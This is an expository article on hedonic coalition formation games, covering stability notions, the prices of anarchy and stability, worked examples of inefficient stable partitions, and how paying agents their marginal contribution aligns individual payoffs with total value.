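# Designing individual preferences in hedonic coalition formation so that stable partitions are efficient

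## Coalitions, stability and the collective objective

A hedonic game is a model of how individuals sort themselves into groups. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and computer scientists have applied it to political parties, alliances between countries, student project groups and teams of robots. A hedonic game consists of a finite set of agents and, for each agent, a ranking of all the groups it could belong to. The word "hedonic" refers to the model's one strong assumption, that an agent cares who is in its own group and is indifferent to how everyone else is arranged. In a game with n agents, each agent ranks 2^(n−1) possible groups, which is 512 for ten agents.

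A coalition is a group of agents, and a lone agent counts as a coalition of one. An outcome of the game is a partition, which assigns each agent to exactly one coalition. When preferences are based on numerical payoffs, u_i(S) is the payoff of agent i in coalition S, and the agent prefers S to T when u_i(S) > u_i(T).

Drèze and Greenberg (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, started this line of work with a model in which people care about both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They found that reaching a Pareto optimal outcome may require transferring goods between coalitions. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, studied the model in which only membership matters. They asked when there is a partition that no group would want to leave to form its own coalition, and found that even strong regularity conditions on preferences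 do not guarantee one. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, added the analysis of agents who move one at a time, and most later work uses their definitions.

### Who may move and who may refuse

A partition is stable when no one who is allowed to change it wants to. Notions of stability differ in who may move and who may object.

| Notion | Who can move | Who can refuse |
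|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | One agent, to another existing coalition or to being alone | Nobody |
| Individually stable | One agent, to the same destinations | Any member of the coalition it wants to join |
| Core stable | Any group, whose members leave their coalitions and form a new one together | Nobody outside the group, but every member must gain |

A partition is Nash stable if u_i(S) ≥ u_i(T ∪ {i}) for every agent i, where S is i's current coalition and T is any other coalition in the partition or the empty set. None of the three notions requires the consent of the members a mover leaves behind.

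A game with two agents shows the effect of a right to refuse entry. Agent 1 wants to be alone and agent 2 wants company. No partition is Nash stable, because agent 1 leaves if they are together and agent 2 joins agent 1 if they are apart. If agent 1 can refuse entry, the partition in which they are apart is individually stable.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, give a three-agent game in which the stability notions disagree. Agent 1 likes {1,2} best, then being alone, then all three together, then {1,3}. Agents 2 and 3 both like the group of three best and being alone least, and each is indifferent between its two possible pairs. The partition {1,2}, {3} is individually stable but not Nash stable, because agent 3 would like to join the pair but agent 1 would refuse. The partition {1}, {2,3} is Nash stable because no agent gains by moving;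 agent 1 would welcome agent 2, but agent 2 is indifferent to the switch. Both partitions are core stable. The group of three, which agents 2 and 3 like best, fails every test in the table because agent 1 would rather be alone. It would be stable if agents 2 and 3 could forbid agent 1 from leaving. Sung and Dimitrov prove that a stable partition exists for any preferences when members of both the coalition an agent wants to join and the one it would leave can veto the move, though agents can then be held in coalitions they want to leave.

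Every Nash stable partition is also individually stable, because Nash stability considers every move an agent could make, including those the receiving coalition would refuse. Suksompong (2018) notes in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. The partition {1,2}, {3} above is core stable but not Nash stable. A partition is Nash stable but not core stable if no agent gains by moving alone, but two agents in different coalitions would both gain by leaving to form a pair. For each of the three notions, some games have no stable partition. For example, a three-agent game has no core stable partition if everyone prefers being in a pair to any other arrangement, agent 1 prefers agent 2 as a partner, agent 2 prefers agent 3, and agent 3 prefers agent 1. Whichever pair forms, one of its members and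 the agent outside would both rather be together.

The appropriate stability notion depends on the setting. In *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) use Nash stability for robot swarms because robots can then switch teams without permission and only have to announce the switch, which saves communication. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, Hasan (2026) studies data owners who train models in groups without pooling their raw data. A newcomer changes the group's model and may make it worse for existing members, so Hasan analyses individual stability alongside Nash stability.

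### Total value, and four workers

Stability depends on what individual agents want, whereas a designer usually wants the coalitions together to produce as much as possible. If v(S) is the value coalition S produces, the total value of a partition is the sum of v(S) over its coalitions. A partition is efficient when no other partition has a higher total value.

A small example will serve throughout. There are four workers. The pair 1-2 produces 500, the pair 3-4 produces 500, and the pair 2-3 produces 800. A worker alone produces 0, and any other group loses 1 per member. Four workers can form fifteen partitions, and these are the ones that matter, with two poor ones for comparison:

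| Partition | Coalition values | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 500 + 500 | 1,000 |
| {2,3}, {1}, {4} | 800 + 0 + 0 | 800 |
| {2,3}, {1,4} | 800 − 2 | 798 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 500 + 0 + 0 | 500 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | −4 | −4 |

The optimum is {1,2}, {3,4}. The best single pair is 2-3, but forming it leaves workers 1 and 4 alone, since neither has another useful partner. No single move leads from {2,3}, {1}, {4} to the optimum, because workers 2 and 3 both have to change partners.

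Two ratios measure how far stable partitions fall short of the optimal total value. The price of anarchy is the optimal total value divided by the total value of the worst stable partition, and the price of stability uses the best stable partition instead. Both are at least 1, and a ratio of 1 means the partition used is optimal. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) calls the price of anarchy the pessimistic measure and the price of stability the optimistic one. If payoffs were set so that the only stable partitions were {{1,2}, {3,4}} and {{2,3}, {1}, {4}}, the price of stability would be 1 and the price of anarchy would be 1,000/800, or 1.25. Published bounds normally cover a whole class of games, so they give the ratio for the worst game in the class.

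Some papers define the price of anarchy as the inverse of the ratio used here. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) and *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) divide the value of the worst equilibrium by that of the optimum, which gives a number between 0 and 1 where higher is better. A price of anarchy of 1/2 in those papers is therefore 2 here.

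Total value is also easy to confuse with the sum of the agents' payoffs, which most of the hedonic-games literature calls social welfare. The two are equal only if each coalition distributes exactly what it produces. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes them because one of its pay schemes can leave part of a team's profit undistributed, and it computes both prices from total profit. In Hasan's model, a coordinator may keep the difference, which still counts towards total value.

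Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes some agent better off and none worse off. Suppose each pair of workers splits its value equally. Switching from {2,3}, {1}, {4} to {1,2}, {3,4} adds 200 in total but cuts workers 2 and 3 from 400 to 250 each, so it is not a Pareto improvement, and both partitions are Pareto optimal. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, point out that a Pareto optimal partition can even have negative social welfare. A stable partition, in turn, may not be Pareto optimal. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, construct a four-agent game where no set of agents can move from {1,2}, {3,4} in a way that benefits all of them, but switching to {2,3}, {1,4} would make agent 4 better off and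 the other three no worse off.

Other objectives depend on how payoffs are distributed. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) evaluates a partition by the payoff of its worst-off agent. In the example, this standard also favours {1,2}, {3,4}, where the equal split gives every worker at least 250. If the value of the pair 2-3 rises to 1,200, however, maximizing the total leaves workers 1 and 4 with nothing, while the worst-off standard still selects the two pairs. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) proposes a compromise, the product of the agents' payoffs, which is zero if any agent gets zero.

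### Where preferences come from

Preferences can be designed when the agents are robots or software, because the designer writes them. Paccagnan and colleagues assign each machine a payoff function, which it maximises using local information. The machines choose resources, such as targets for vehicles, and when each machine chooses one target, their choices partition them into teams. Paccagnan and colleagues show that payoffs that differ from the collective objective can carry much better guarantees than giving every machine the objective itself. These payoffs don't have to sum to a particular total, since a robot's payoff is only a number in its program.

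People and firms have their own interests, which the designer can influence only through pay or credit. In Hasan's model, a data owner's payoff is the transfer it receives minus its own cost of taking part, so the rule that sets transfers also sets preferences over coalitions. Unlike the robots' payoffs, these transfers require actual money. A pay rule is budget feasible if the members' payoffs never add up to more than the coalition's value, and budget balanced if they add up to it exactly. The designer also has to know the participants' costs to produce the intended preferences.

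Often a designer can neither program the agents nor set their pay. Students who want to work with their friends, for example, already have their own preferences. An organiser can still propose a good partition or change who may refuse whom, but cannot choose the students' payoffs. Results about games with fixed preferences matter for design mainly because they identify kinds of preferences that lead to stable or efficient partitions, which a designer who controls payoffs can then try to reproduce.

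### Exact potentials

Much of the work on design relies on one device for making sure that a stable partition exists. Suppose some function Φ assigns a number to every partition, and whenever a single agent moves, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff:

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = u_i(after) − u_i(before).

Such a function is an exact potential. A finite set of agents has finitely many partitions, so at least one of them maximizes Φ. No agent in that partition can gain by changing coalitions, because the gain would raise Φ above its maximum. The partition is therefore Nash stable.

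The same reasoning applies to agents who know nothing about Φ and move, one at a time, whenever moving benefits them. Each such move raises Φ, so the agents never return to a partition they have left. Because there are finitely many partitions, the moves must stop, and they stop at a partition where no agent can gain by moving. The pair in which agent 1 flees and agent 2 follows has no potential, because their moves form a cycle and Φ would have to rise at every step.

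Suksompong gives the example of a police department split into subdivisions, within which the chief can form teams. Every possible team has a value, and an officer's payoff is the sum of the values of all possible teams in the subdivision that include that officer. Let Φ be the sum of the values of all teams that can form inside any subdivision. When an officer transfers, the only teams that become possible or stop being possible are those that include that officer, so Φ changes by exactly the officer's gain or loss.

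The guarantee covers only moves by single agents, with or without a right of refusal, and not moves by groups. Suksompong cites a game by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez in which any two agents value each other equally, so a potential exists, but no partition is core stable. The moves may also stop at a partition that no single move can improve, even though Φ is higher elsewhere. Hasan corrects an earlier version of his own paper on this point. Augustine and colleagues note that the number of moves needed to reach a stopping point can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Φ also need not be related to total value, so agents can reach its maximum and still produce little.

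### The design problem

Given the agents and the value function v, the designer's task is to choose a payoff u_i(S) for every coalition S and every member i of S, within the budget if the payoffs are money. The resulting hedonic game should have a stable partition, its stable partitions should have a total value close to the optimum, and the agents should be able to reach one of them in a reasonable number of moves. The condition on value is weaker if the designer can steer the agents towards a particular partition, because then only the best stable partition needs to be good, which means a price of stability near 1. Otherwise every stable partition needs to be good, which means a price of anarchy near 1.

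Guaranteeing that a stable partition exists is of little use on its own. If every agent receives zero in every coalition, every partition is Nash stable, including the one that puts all four workers in a single group with a value of −4. Hasan observes that this rule even respects the budget whenever no coalition has negative value.

A designer who already knows the optimum can make it stable just as easily, by giving each worker a payoff of 1 for being in {1,2} or {3,4} and 0 for being in any other coalition. No worker then has a reason to leave. But such a designer could often just assign the best partition. The problem is worth posing because designers usually don't know the optimum, so the useful answers are general rules that turn any value function of a certain kind into payoffs. In Paccagnan and colleagues' work, the designer commits to such a rule before learning how many agents there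 will be or what choices they will have.

Computational hardness also limits payoff rules. Bullinger and colleagues consider games in which a coalition's value is a sum over its pairs, some of them negative. They prove that guaranteeing even a fraction 1/n^(1−ε) of the optimum is NP-hard for any small positive ε, so no fast algorithm can do it for all such games unless P = NP. A computer can simulate agents who follow an easily computed rule, so if their moves always led quickly to a nearly optimal partition, the simulation would be such an algorithm. For games this general, an easily computed rule with a price of anarchy near 1 must therefore have stable partitions that the agents sometimes cannot find in any reasonable time.

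## Why stable partitions can have low total value

Agents can settle on a poor partition even in a game small enough to solve by hand, where computational hardness is not a problem. This can happen because the payoffs favour the wrong coalition, an agent ignores how its move affects others, reaching a better partition requires several agents to move together, or the game has no stable partition.

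### Payoffs that favour the wrong coalition

In *Designing Profit Shares in Matching and Coalition Formation Games*, Hoefer and Wagner use the four workers to show how splitting value equally can make a stable partition inefficient. The optimal partition, {1,2}, {3,4}, is worth 1,000 and gives each worker 250. Workers 2 and 3 would get 400 each as a pair, so they leave their partners, and the resulting partition is worth only 800. Workers 2 and 3 gain a total of 300, while workers 1 and 4 lose a total of 500. Dividing the same pair values of 500 and 800 differently could prevent this by making worker 2 prefer worker 1 to worker 3.

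The total falls most when players 2 and 3 gain only slightly by forming a pair. If their pair produced only 501, they would still gain 50 cents each by forming it, and the total would fall from 1,000 to 501. If it produced more than 1,000, forming it would raise the total. Equal splitting can lose more value when coalitions are larger. Hoefer and Wagner put the worst-case loss at a factor of k when coalitions have up to k members.

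All this assumes that workers 2 and 3 can leave together. If workers move one at a time, worker 2 can reach worker 3 only by joining the pair {3,4}, and a group of three loses money. The 1,000 partition is therefore Nash stable. The 800 partition, {2,3}, {1}, {4}, is also Nash stable, so equal splitting has a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1.25 under single moves. Under core stability, only the 800 partition is stable, and both prices are 1.25.

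When workers move one at a time, the partition they reach depends on the order in which they move. Suppose all four start alone. If worker 2 moves first, it joins worker 3, and the total stays at 800 from then on. If worker 1 moves first and joins worker 2, the outcome depends on who moves next. Worker 3 or 4 would join the other to form the second pair, but worker 2 would leave worker 1 for worker 3.

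### Effects on others that a mover ignores

An agent who changes coalitions affects the members it leaves and the members it joins, and its own payoff need not reflect either effect.

*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) gives an example of harm to those left behind. Three data owners hold 1, 8 and 15 samples, and each wants a model with a low error on its own kind of data. The objective is to minimize the sum of their errors, weighted by sample counts. The best partition puts the two smaller owners together and leaves the largest alone, for a total of 21.778. The smallest owner can then cut its error from 2.691 to 2.382 by joining the largest, which agrees because its error falls from 0.667 to 0.633. The middle owner is left alone, and its error rises from 1.136 to 1.25. Weighted by its eight samples, this increase outweighs both gains, so the total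 rises to 21.875. The new partition is the only individually stable one.

The loss is under half a percent, but the example shows that a right to refuse entry does not protect the partner whom an agent leaves behind. Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that, in their model, an agent on its own wants to join a group exactly when joining lowers the total error. An agent's interest can therefore conflict with the collective interest only when the agent leaves one group for another.

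An agent that joins a coalition can gain little while greatly reducing the payoffs of its members. *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which an agent's payoff is the sum of the values it attaches to the other members, divided by the size of the coalition. Suppose there are ten agents, and agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1,000. Agent 1 and each of the remaining eight value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. In a coalition of two, agents 1 and 2 get 500 each. A third agent who joins them raises its own payoff from 0 to 1/3 and cuts theirs to about 333 each. The other seven have the same reason to join, so the only Nash stable partition puts all ten in one coalition, with a total of 201.6. The optimal total is 1,000, nearly 5 times what even the best stable partition achieves. With n agents, this ratio approaches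 n/2 as the value that agents 1 and 2 attach to each other grows. If members could refuse entry, agents 1 and 2 would avoid this loss by turning the others away.

Members' right to exclude newcomers lowers total value when the newcomers would gain more than the members lose. Brânzei and Larson, in *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap*, study additively separable games, in which an agent's payoff is the sum of the values it attaches to the other members of its coalition. In one of their examples, a central agent and a friend value each other at 1. The central agent values every other agent at −1, while each of those agents values the central agent at a large number W. With three of these other agents and W = 101, putting everyone together yields a total of 302, but the central agent's payoff is −2. It prefers to be with its friend alone, which reduces the total to 2. That is the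 only core stable partition if a group may leave whenever at least one member gains and none loses, a stricter test than requiring every member to gain. Since W can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss, even in the best stable partition.

One remedy is to require the consent of both the coalition an agent joins and the one it leaves. As *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) notes, every permitted move then raises the sum of payoffs, because the mover gains and nobody loses, so the moves must eventually stop. But they can stop at a partition with low total value. Requiring consent only rules out moves, so under equal splitting the four workers would still be stuck at {2,3}, {1}, {4}.

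### Valleys that single moves cannot cross

A stable partition can have low total value even when every agent's interests agree with the collective objective. In Hasan's example, agents 1 and 2 each get 10 from being together, and so do agents 3 and 4. Every agent loses 4 for each member of the other pair in its coalition. The optimum is {1,2}, {3,4}, with a total of 40. If all four are together, each gets 10 − 8 = 2, for a total of 8. This partition is still Nash stable, because an agent who left would be alone and get 0.

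Two moves would lead to the optimum:

| Step | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| Agent 1 leaves | 0, −8, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Agent 2 joins agent 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 |

The second move would gain agent 2 18, but agent 1 would first have to lose 2. Neither of the earlier problems occurs here. The members of each coalition together receive exactly what it produces, and because both members of a pair gain or lose the same amount from each other, a mover's own gain always equals the combined gain of everyone else. The agents are stuck at a local maximum of total value, which no single move can improve. The ratio of the optimal total to the stable total has no upper limit. If the loss per mismatched pair is 4.9 instead of 4, the four agents together produce only 0.8, against the same optimum of 40.

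Bilò and colleagues find the same problem in a line of agents who each value only their immediate neighbours, at 1. If 100 agents form one coalition, no payoff exceeds 2/100 and the total is 1.98, whereas fifty neighbouring pairs would produce 50. The single coalition is still stable, because an agent who left it would be alone and get 0. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) divides by the number of other members instead of by the coalition's full size. The totals become 2 and 100, so this change doesn't remove the problem.

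Sometimes a partition with low total value is stable because no agent can change its own cost by moving alone. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye and Soheil, 2026) considers agents such as runners who want training partners of similar pace. Suppose there are only two groups, each with two slow and two fast runners, and each runner's cost is the largest difference in pace between it and anyone in its group. Every runner has the same cost in either group, so nobody gains by moving. Separating the slow runners from the fast ones would bring all costs to zero, but it takes four moves, and the first benefits no one.

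### Games that never settle

Splitting a coalition's value equally can recreate the earlier conflict between an agent who wants company and one who wants to be alone, which leaves no Nash stable partition. Suppose agent 1 produces 10 alone, agent 2 produces nothing alone, and together they produce 8. Agent 2 joins agent 1 to get 4 instead of 0, and agent 1 then leaves to get 10 instead of 4. The total alternates between 10 and 8 for as long as they keep moving, and the prices of anarchy and stability are undefined because no partition is stable. In Hasan's experiments, four participants trained image classifiers on unevenly distributed data. When coalitions split their surplus equally, three of the five test cases had no Nash stable partition.

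Even when any two agents value each other equally, they can keep switching coalitions indefinitely if each agent's payoff is its total value for the other members divided by the coalition's size. In a four-agent game by Bilò and colleagues, agent 2 and each of agents 1 and 3 value each other at 10, agents 2 and 4 value each other at 1, and agents 1 and 3 strongly dislike each other. Agent 4 values no one else positively, so it follows agent 2 into every coalition. Agent 2 gets 11/3 with agents 1 and 4, and can get 5 by joining agent 3, who is alone. Agent 4 then follows, which lowers agent 2's payoff to 11/3 again, so agent 2 returns to agent 1. As these moves repeat, the total value alternates between 10 and about 7.3.

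*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies games in which each agent's value for each other agent is drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its values for the other members of its coalition. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a Nash stable partition exists tends to zero. However, the paper gives a fast algorithm that, with probability approaching 1, finds a partition in which every agent that wants to move faces an objection both from its own coalition and from the one it wants to join. The coalitions in this partition are small, with sizes proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents. The negative result depends on likes and dislikes being balanced. If values lean positive, a single coalition of all agents is very likely to be Nash stable, though it need not be the best partition.

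### The same game under different stability notions

Allowing groups to move together changes the verdict on these examples, and not always for the better.

| Game | Optimal total | Totals of Nash stable partitions | Totals of core stable partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four workers, equal splitting | 1,000 | 1,000 and 800 | 800 |
| Two pairs that dislike each other | 40 | 40 and 8 | 40 |
| Valuable pair with eight hangers-on | 1,000 | 201.6 | 1,000 |
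| Producer of 10 and its follower | 10 | None exist | 10 |

In the second game, agents 1 and 2 can deviate together and raise their payoffs from 2 to 10 without passing through the lower payoffs in between. In the first, joint deviation lets workers 2 and 3 break up the optimal partition. In the last two games, core stability helps instead because it prevents an unwelcome agent from joining an existing coalition.

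Robots that switch teams without permission may therefore crowd into a valuable pair's team, while firms that negotiate contracts privately are more likely to behave like workers 2 and 3.

### Bounds for preferences that nobody designed

Most efficiency results concern preferences whose form is given, not chosen by a designer. When agents minimise costs, as data owners and runners do, the prices of anarchy and stability divide the cost of a stable partition by the cost of the optimum, so the best possible value is still 1.

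| Source | Preferences | Stability notion | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brânzei and Larson | Additively separable, symmetric | Core | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Brânzei and Larson | Additively separable, not symmetric | Core | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Hasan | Additively separable, symmetric | Nash | Unbounded | 1 |
| Bilò and colleagues | Fractional, no negative values | Nash | At most n − 1 | Can grow in proportion to n |
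| Donahue and Kleinberg | Errors in federated learning | Individual | At most 9 | At most 9 |
| de la Haye and Soheil | Distances on a line | Nash | Unbounded in almost all cases | Above 1 in general |

Brânzei and Larson show why the loss is limited when groups can move and preferences are symmetric, meaning that any two agents attach the same value to each other. In a core stable partition, the members of any coalition from the optimum can't all gain by leaving to form it, so at least one of them already gets at least as much as it would there. The same argument applies to the rest once that member is set aside, and it can be repeated until nobody remains. Each member's current payoff is then at least the sum of its values for those set aside after it. Adding these sums counts every pair in the optimal coalition once, whereas the optimal total counts it twice, once for each member, so the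 stable partition achieves at least half the optimum. Brânzei and Larson's worst case resembles the four workers with a middle pair worth 501. It has two good pairs, and a member of one pair and a member of the other like each other slightly more than their own partners.

Typical losses are smaller. Brânzei and Larson generated random symmetric games with 4 to 10 agents and whole-number values between −W and W, 1,000 games for each W. Every game had a core stable partition when a group could leave only if all its members gained. The best such partition was on average within 1% of the optimum. The optimal total value was on average 1.69 times that of the worst one for W = 1 and about 1.20 times for W = 700.

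When agents can only move alone, symmetric preferences do not prevent the worst stable partition from having low total value, since the game with the valley is symmetric. They do guarantee that some optimal partition is Nash stable, because the total value is then exactly twice a potential function.

In fractional games without negative values, an agent can always join its favourite partner, in a coalition of at most n members, and so secure at least 1/n of the value it attaches to that partner. It can never get more than (n − 1)/n of that value, which gives the bound of n − 1. The line of neighbours shows that the loss can grow in proportion to n. The best stable partition does better when all values are 0 or 1, so that no pair is worth far more than another. If the graph of friendships has no cycles, every optimal partition is Nash stable, and if it has no triangles, the price of stability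 is at most 18/7. For arbitrary friendship graphs, Bilò and colleagues show that the price of stability can come arbitrarily close to 2 and cite a later lower bound of about 2.22, but leave open whether any constant limits it. Even where good stable partitions exist, agents who always make their best available move may cycle forever, so they need some coordination to reach one.

Donahue and Kleinberg's bound of nine holds because partners can reduce a data owner's error only so much. An owner can always train alone, so in a stable partition its error is at most μ/n, where n is its number of samples and μ is the average noise in the data. For an owner with many samples, no set of partners can reduce the error below half of μ/n. An owner with fewer samples can't get below σ², a measure of how much the owners' true models differ, because its partners' data describe somewhat different populations.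 Any owner with at least μ/(9σ²) samples therefore has at most nine times the lowest error it could achieve in any group. For owners with fewer samples than this, errors are at most 7.25σ² if their group has enough data in total. If it doesn't, the only stable arrangement puts all such owners together.

This result requires stability, because an unstable arrangement that puts every owner alone or all owners together can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. When every owner has at least μ/σ² samples, every individually stable or core stable partition is optimal. The bound of nine assumes that owners estimate an average and that the coordinator weights their models by sample count. It may be far above the true worst-case ratio, since Donahue and Kleinberg's own example has a ratio of only 1.0045.

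No comparable limit exists for the runners. De la Haye and Soheil prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded for three ways of measuring cost: the average difference from the rest of the group, the largest difference, and the share of members beyond a set distance. The one exception is the average difference with exactly two groups and agents who don't mind being alone. The price of anarchy is unbounded partly because the optimal cost can be zero, which makes any positive cost, however small, infinitely worse in relative terms.

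The results on the best stable partition are more informative, because they compare agents who move alone with pairs who trade places. If group sizes are fixed and two agents swap only when both gain, some optimal partition is always stable. If agents can move alone, there may be no stable optimal partition. Consider seven runners with values 1, 1, 1 in one group and 4, 6, 8, 8 in the other, where each runner's cost is its average difference from the rest of its group. This partition is optimal, with a total cost of 9.33. The runner with value 4 can cut its cost from 3.33 to 3 by joining the three 1s. Its move lowers the cost of each 8 by 1 but raises the cost of each 1 by 1, so the total rises to 10. If runners could only swap, one of the 1s would have to take the 4's place, and none would agree because its own cost would rise.

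## Paying each agent its marginal contribution

A designer can make agents take account of their effect on others by paying each one the difference that its presence makes to its coalition. Under this marginal-contribution rule, the payoff of agent i in coalition S is

u_i(S) = v(S) − v(S without i).

An empty coalition is worth 0, so a lone agent gets what it produces. Under equal splitting, the follower chased the producer of 10 forever, but this rule ends the chase. The two produce 8 together, so the follower would get 8 − 10 = −2 by joining and prefers to stay alone with 0.

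### Why a mover's gain equals the change in total value

Suppose agent i leaves coalition S and joins coalition T. No other coalition changes, so the change in total value is

[v(S without i) + v(T with i)] − [v(S) + v(T)]
= [v(T with i) − v(T)] − [v(S) − v(S without i)].

The second line is agent i's payoff after the move minus its payoff before, so total value is an exact potential. A partition with the highest total value is therefore Nash stable, and the price of stability is 1. If agents move one at a time, each raising its own payoff, they eventually stop moving. The derivation assumes nothing about v, so these results hold whether agents help or hinder each other.

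No other hedonic payoff has this property, except that the designer may add a fixed amount to an agent's payoff in every coalition. Suppose agent i is alone and joins T. Total value changes by v(T with i) − v(T) − v({i}), so agent i's payoff must change by exactly this amount. The payoff the designer chooses for agent i when it is alone therefore determines all its other payoffs.

### Paying everyone the grand total

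A simpler way to align interests is to give every agent the total value of the whole partition. A mover's gain then equals the change in total value. But the game is no longer hedonic, because an agent's payoff depends on coalitions it does not belong to. Worker 1, paired with worker 2, would get 1,000 while workers 3 and 4 are together and 500 while they are apart. Under the marginal-contribution rule, worker 1 gets 500 in both cases. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2022) call the total-value payoff the "common interest" design in *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* and note that it is non-local, since an agent needs information about the whole system to compute it.

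The two rules nevertheless have the same Nash stable partitions. An agent's payoffs under the two rules differ by the total value that the others would produce without it, which the agent cannot change by moving. Giving every agent the grand total as its payoff therefore requires more information without improving the stable partitions.

It also makes learning harder. In a group of a thousand agents, the grand total changes mostly because of what the other 999 do, so an agent that tries a new coalition can hardly tell whether the move helped. This problem led David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center to advocate marginal contributions as goals for learning machines. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) calls the rule "wonderful life utility" because it resembles the change in the collective objective if the agent "had never existed". The name alludes to the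 film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would be like if he had never been born.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* places the rule in a larger family of payoffs, each equal to the collective objective minus some quantity that the agent's own choice cannot affect. Any such payoff aligns the agent's interest with the objective. The grand total is the case where nothing is subtracted. The wonderful life utility removes much of the noise that other agents create, so learning agents usually reach better totals with it.

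### From network routers to vehicles

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) tests these ideas on data networks, where routers usually send each packet along the path that is fastest for that packet and ignore the delay it causes to others. The paper illustrates the harm of this shortest-path routing with six drivers who travel between two towns. They split evenly between two highways, at a cost of 83 each. After a new road connects the highways and every driver chooses the best route for itself, the cost rises to 92 each. In the paper's network simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with routers whose goals took account of the whole network, even though those routers had only rough estimates of the costs.

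Gürdal Arslan, Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma applied the rule to autonomous vehicles that choose their own targets. Suppose two vehicles can choose between two targets, worth 100 and 60, and each vehicle has a 1 in 2 chance of destroying the target it chooses. One vehicle on the first target produces an expected value of 50, and two produce 75. One vehicle on the second target produces 30. If vehicles on the same target split its expected value equally, both choose the first target, where each gets 37.5, and the total is 75. Under the marginal-contribution rule, each would get only the 25 that a second vehicle adds there. One vehicle therefore moves to the second target, where it gets 30, and the total rises to 80.

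In this example, a coalition's value depends on its task as well as its members. The derivation above still works if each task has its own value function, because a move affects only the task the agent leaves and the one it joins.

### A price of anarchy of at most 2

The second vehicle on a target adds less than the first. A value function is submodular if an agent never adds more to a coalition than it would to any subset of that coalition. In the Fair Value games studied by Augustine and colleagues, n workers choose among m companies, with m ≤ n. Each company has a submodular value function that never decreases when a worker joins, and it pays each worker their marginal contribution.

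Total pay then never exceeds a company's value. If the workers arrive one at a time, their contributions on arrival add up to the company's value, and each worker contributes at least as much on arrival as it does once everyone is there. Anything left over goes to the company's owners.

In the 2011 version of their paper, Augustine and colleagues call games with submodular values "convex". This is confusing because in most of game theory a convex game is one in which agents add *more* to larger coalitions. The journal version omits the word.

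Any Nash stable assignment in a Fair Value game has a total value of at least half the optimum. To prove this, let Q_k be the workers of company k in a stable assignment and O_k its workers in an optimal one.

1. A worker who is in O_k but not in Q_k could join company k now and would not gain by it. Its current pay is therefore at least what it would add to Q_k.
2. Add these inequalities for all such workers. Because values are submodular, the amounts they would each add separately sum to at least what they would add together, so their combined pay is at least v_k(Q_k ∪ O_k) − v_k(Q_k).
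3. Extra workers never lower a company's value, so their combined pay is at least v_k(O_k) − v_k(Q_k).
4. Add this up over all companies. Nobody's pay is negative, so the total pay of all workers is at least the optimal total value minus the stable one. But total pay is at most the stable total value, so the optimum is at most twice the stable total.

Augustine and colleagues show that even if workers move only when their pay would rise by more than a fraction α, the price of anarchy is at most 2 + α.

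Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2012) recount in *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare* that Adrian Vetta had proved this bound for a broader class of games, in which each agent gets *at least* its marginal contribution. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the payoffs in Vetta's "basic utility system" are the same as the wonderful life utility. Augustine and colleagues credit Marden and Adam Wierman with an independent proof for agents who choose among resources.

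The bound is interesting only because the companies are limited in number or differ from one another. Suppose instead that agents can form any coalitions they like, including working alone, and that one submodular function gives the value of every coalition. No coalition then produces more than its members would produce separately, so it is optimal for every agent to work alone. Every Nash stable partition is also optimal, because each agent must get at least what it would produce alone and total payoffs cannot exceed total value. A designer has a problem to solve only when agents compete for a limited set of tasks, such as when twenty vehicles share five targets.

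### How agents get stuck at half the optimum

Two workers and three jobs are enough to bring the loss close to a factor of 2. Either worker can do job A, which is worth 100. Only worker 1 can do job B, worth 99, and only worker 2 can do job C, worth 1. A second worker on the same job adds nothing. If worker 1 does A and worker 2 does C, the total is 101. Worker 1 would lose 1 by switching to B, and worker 2 would contribute nothing to A while worker 1 is there, so neither moves. The optimum is for worker 1 to do B and worker 2 to do A, for a total of 199.

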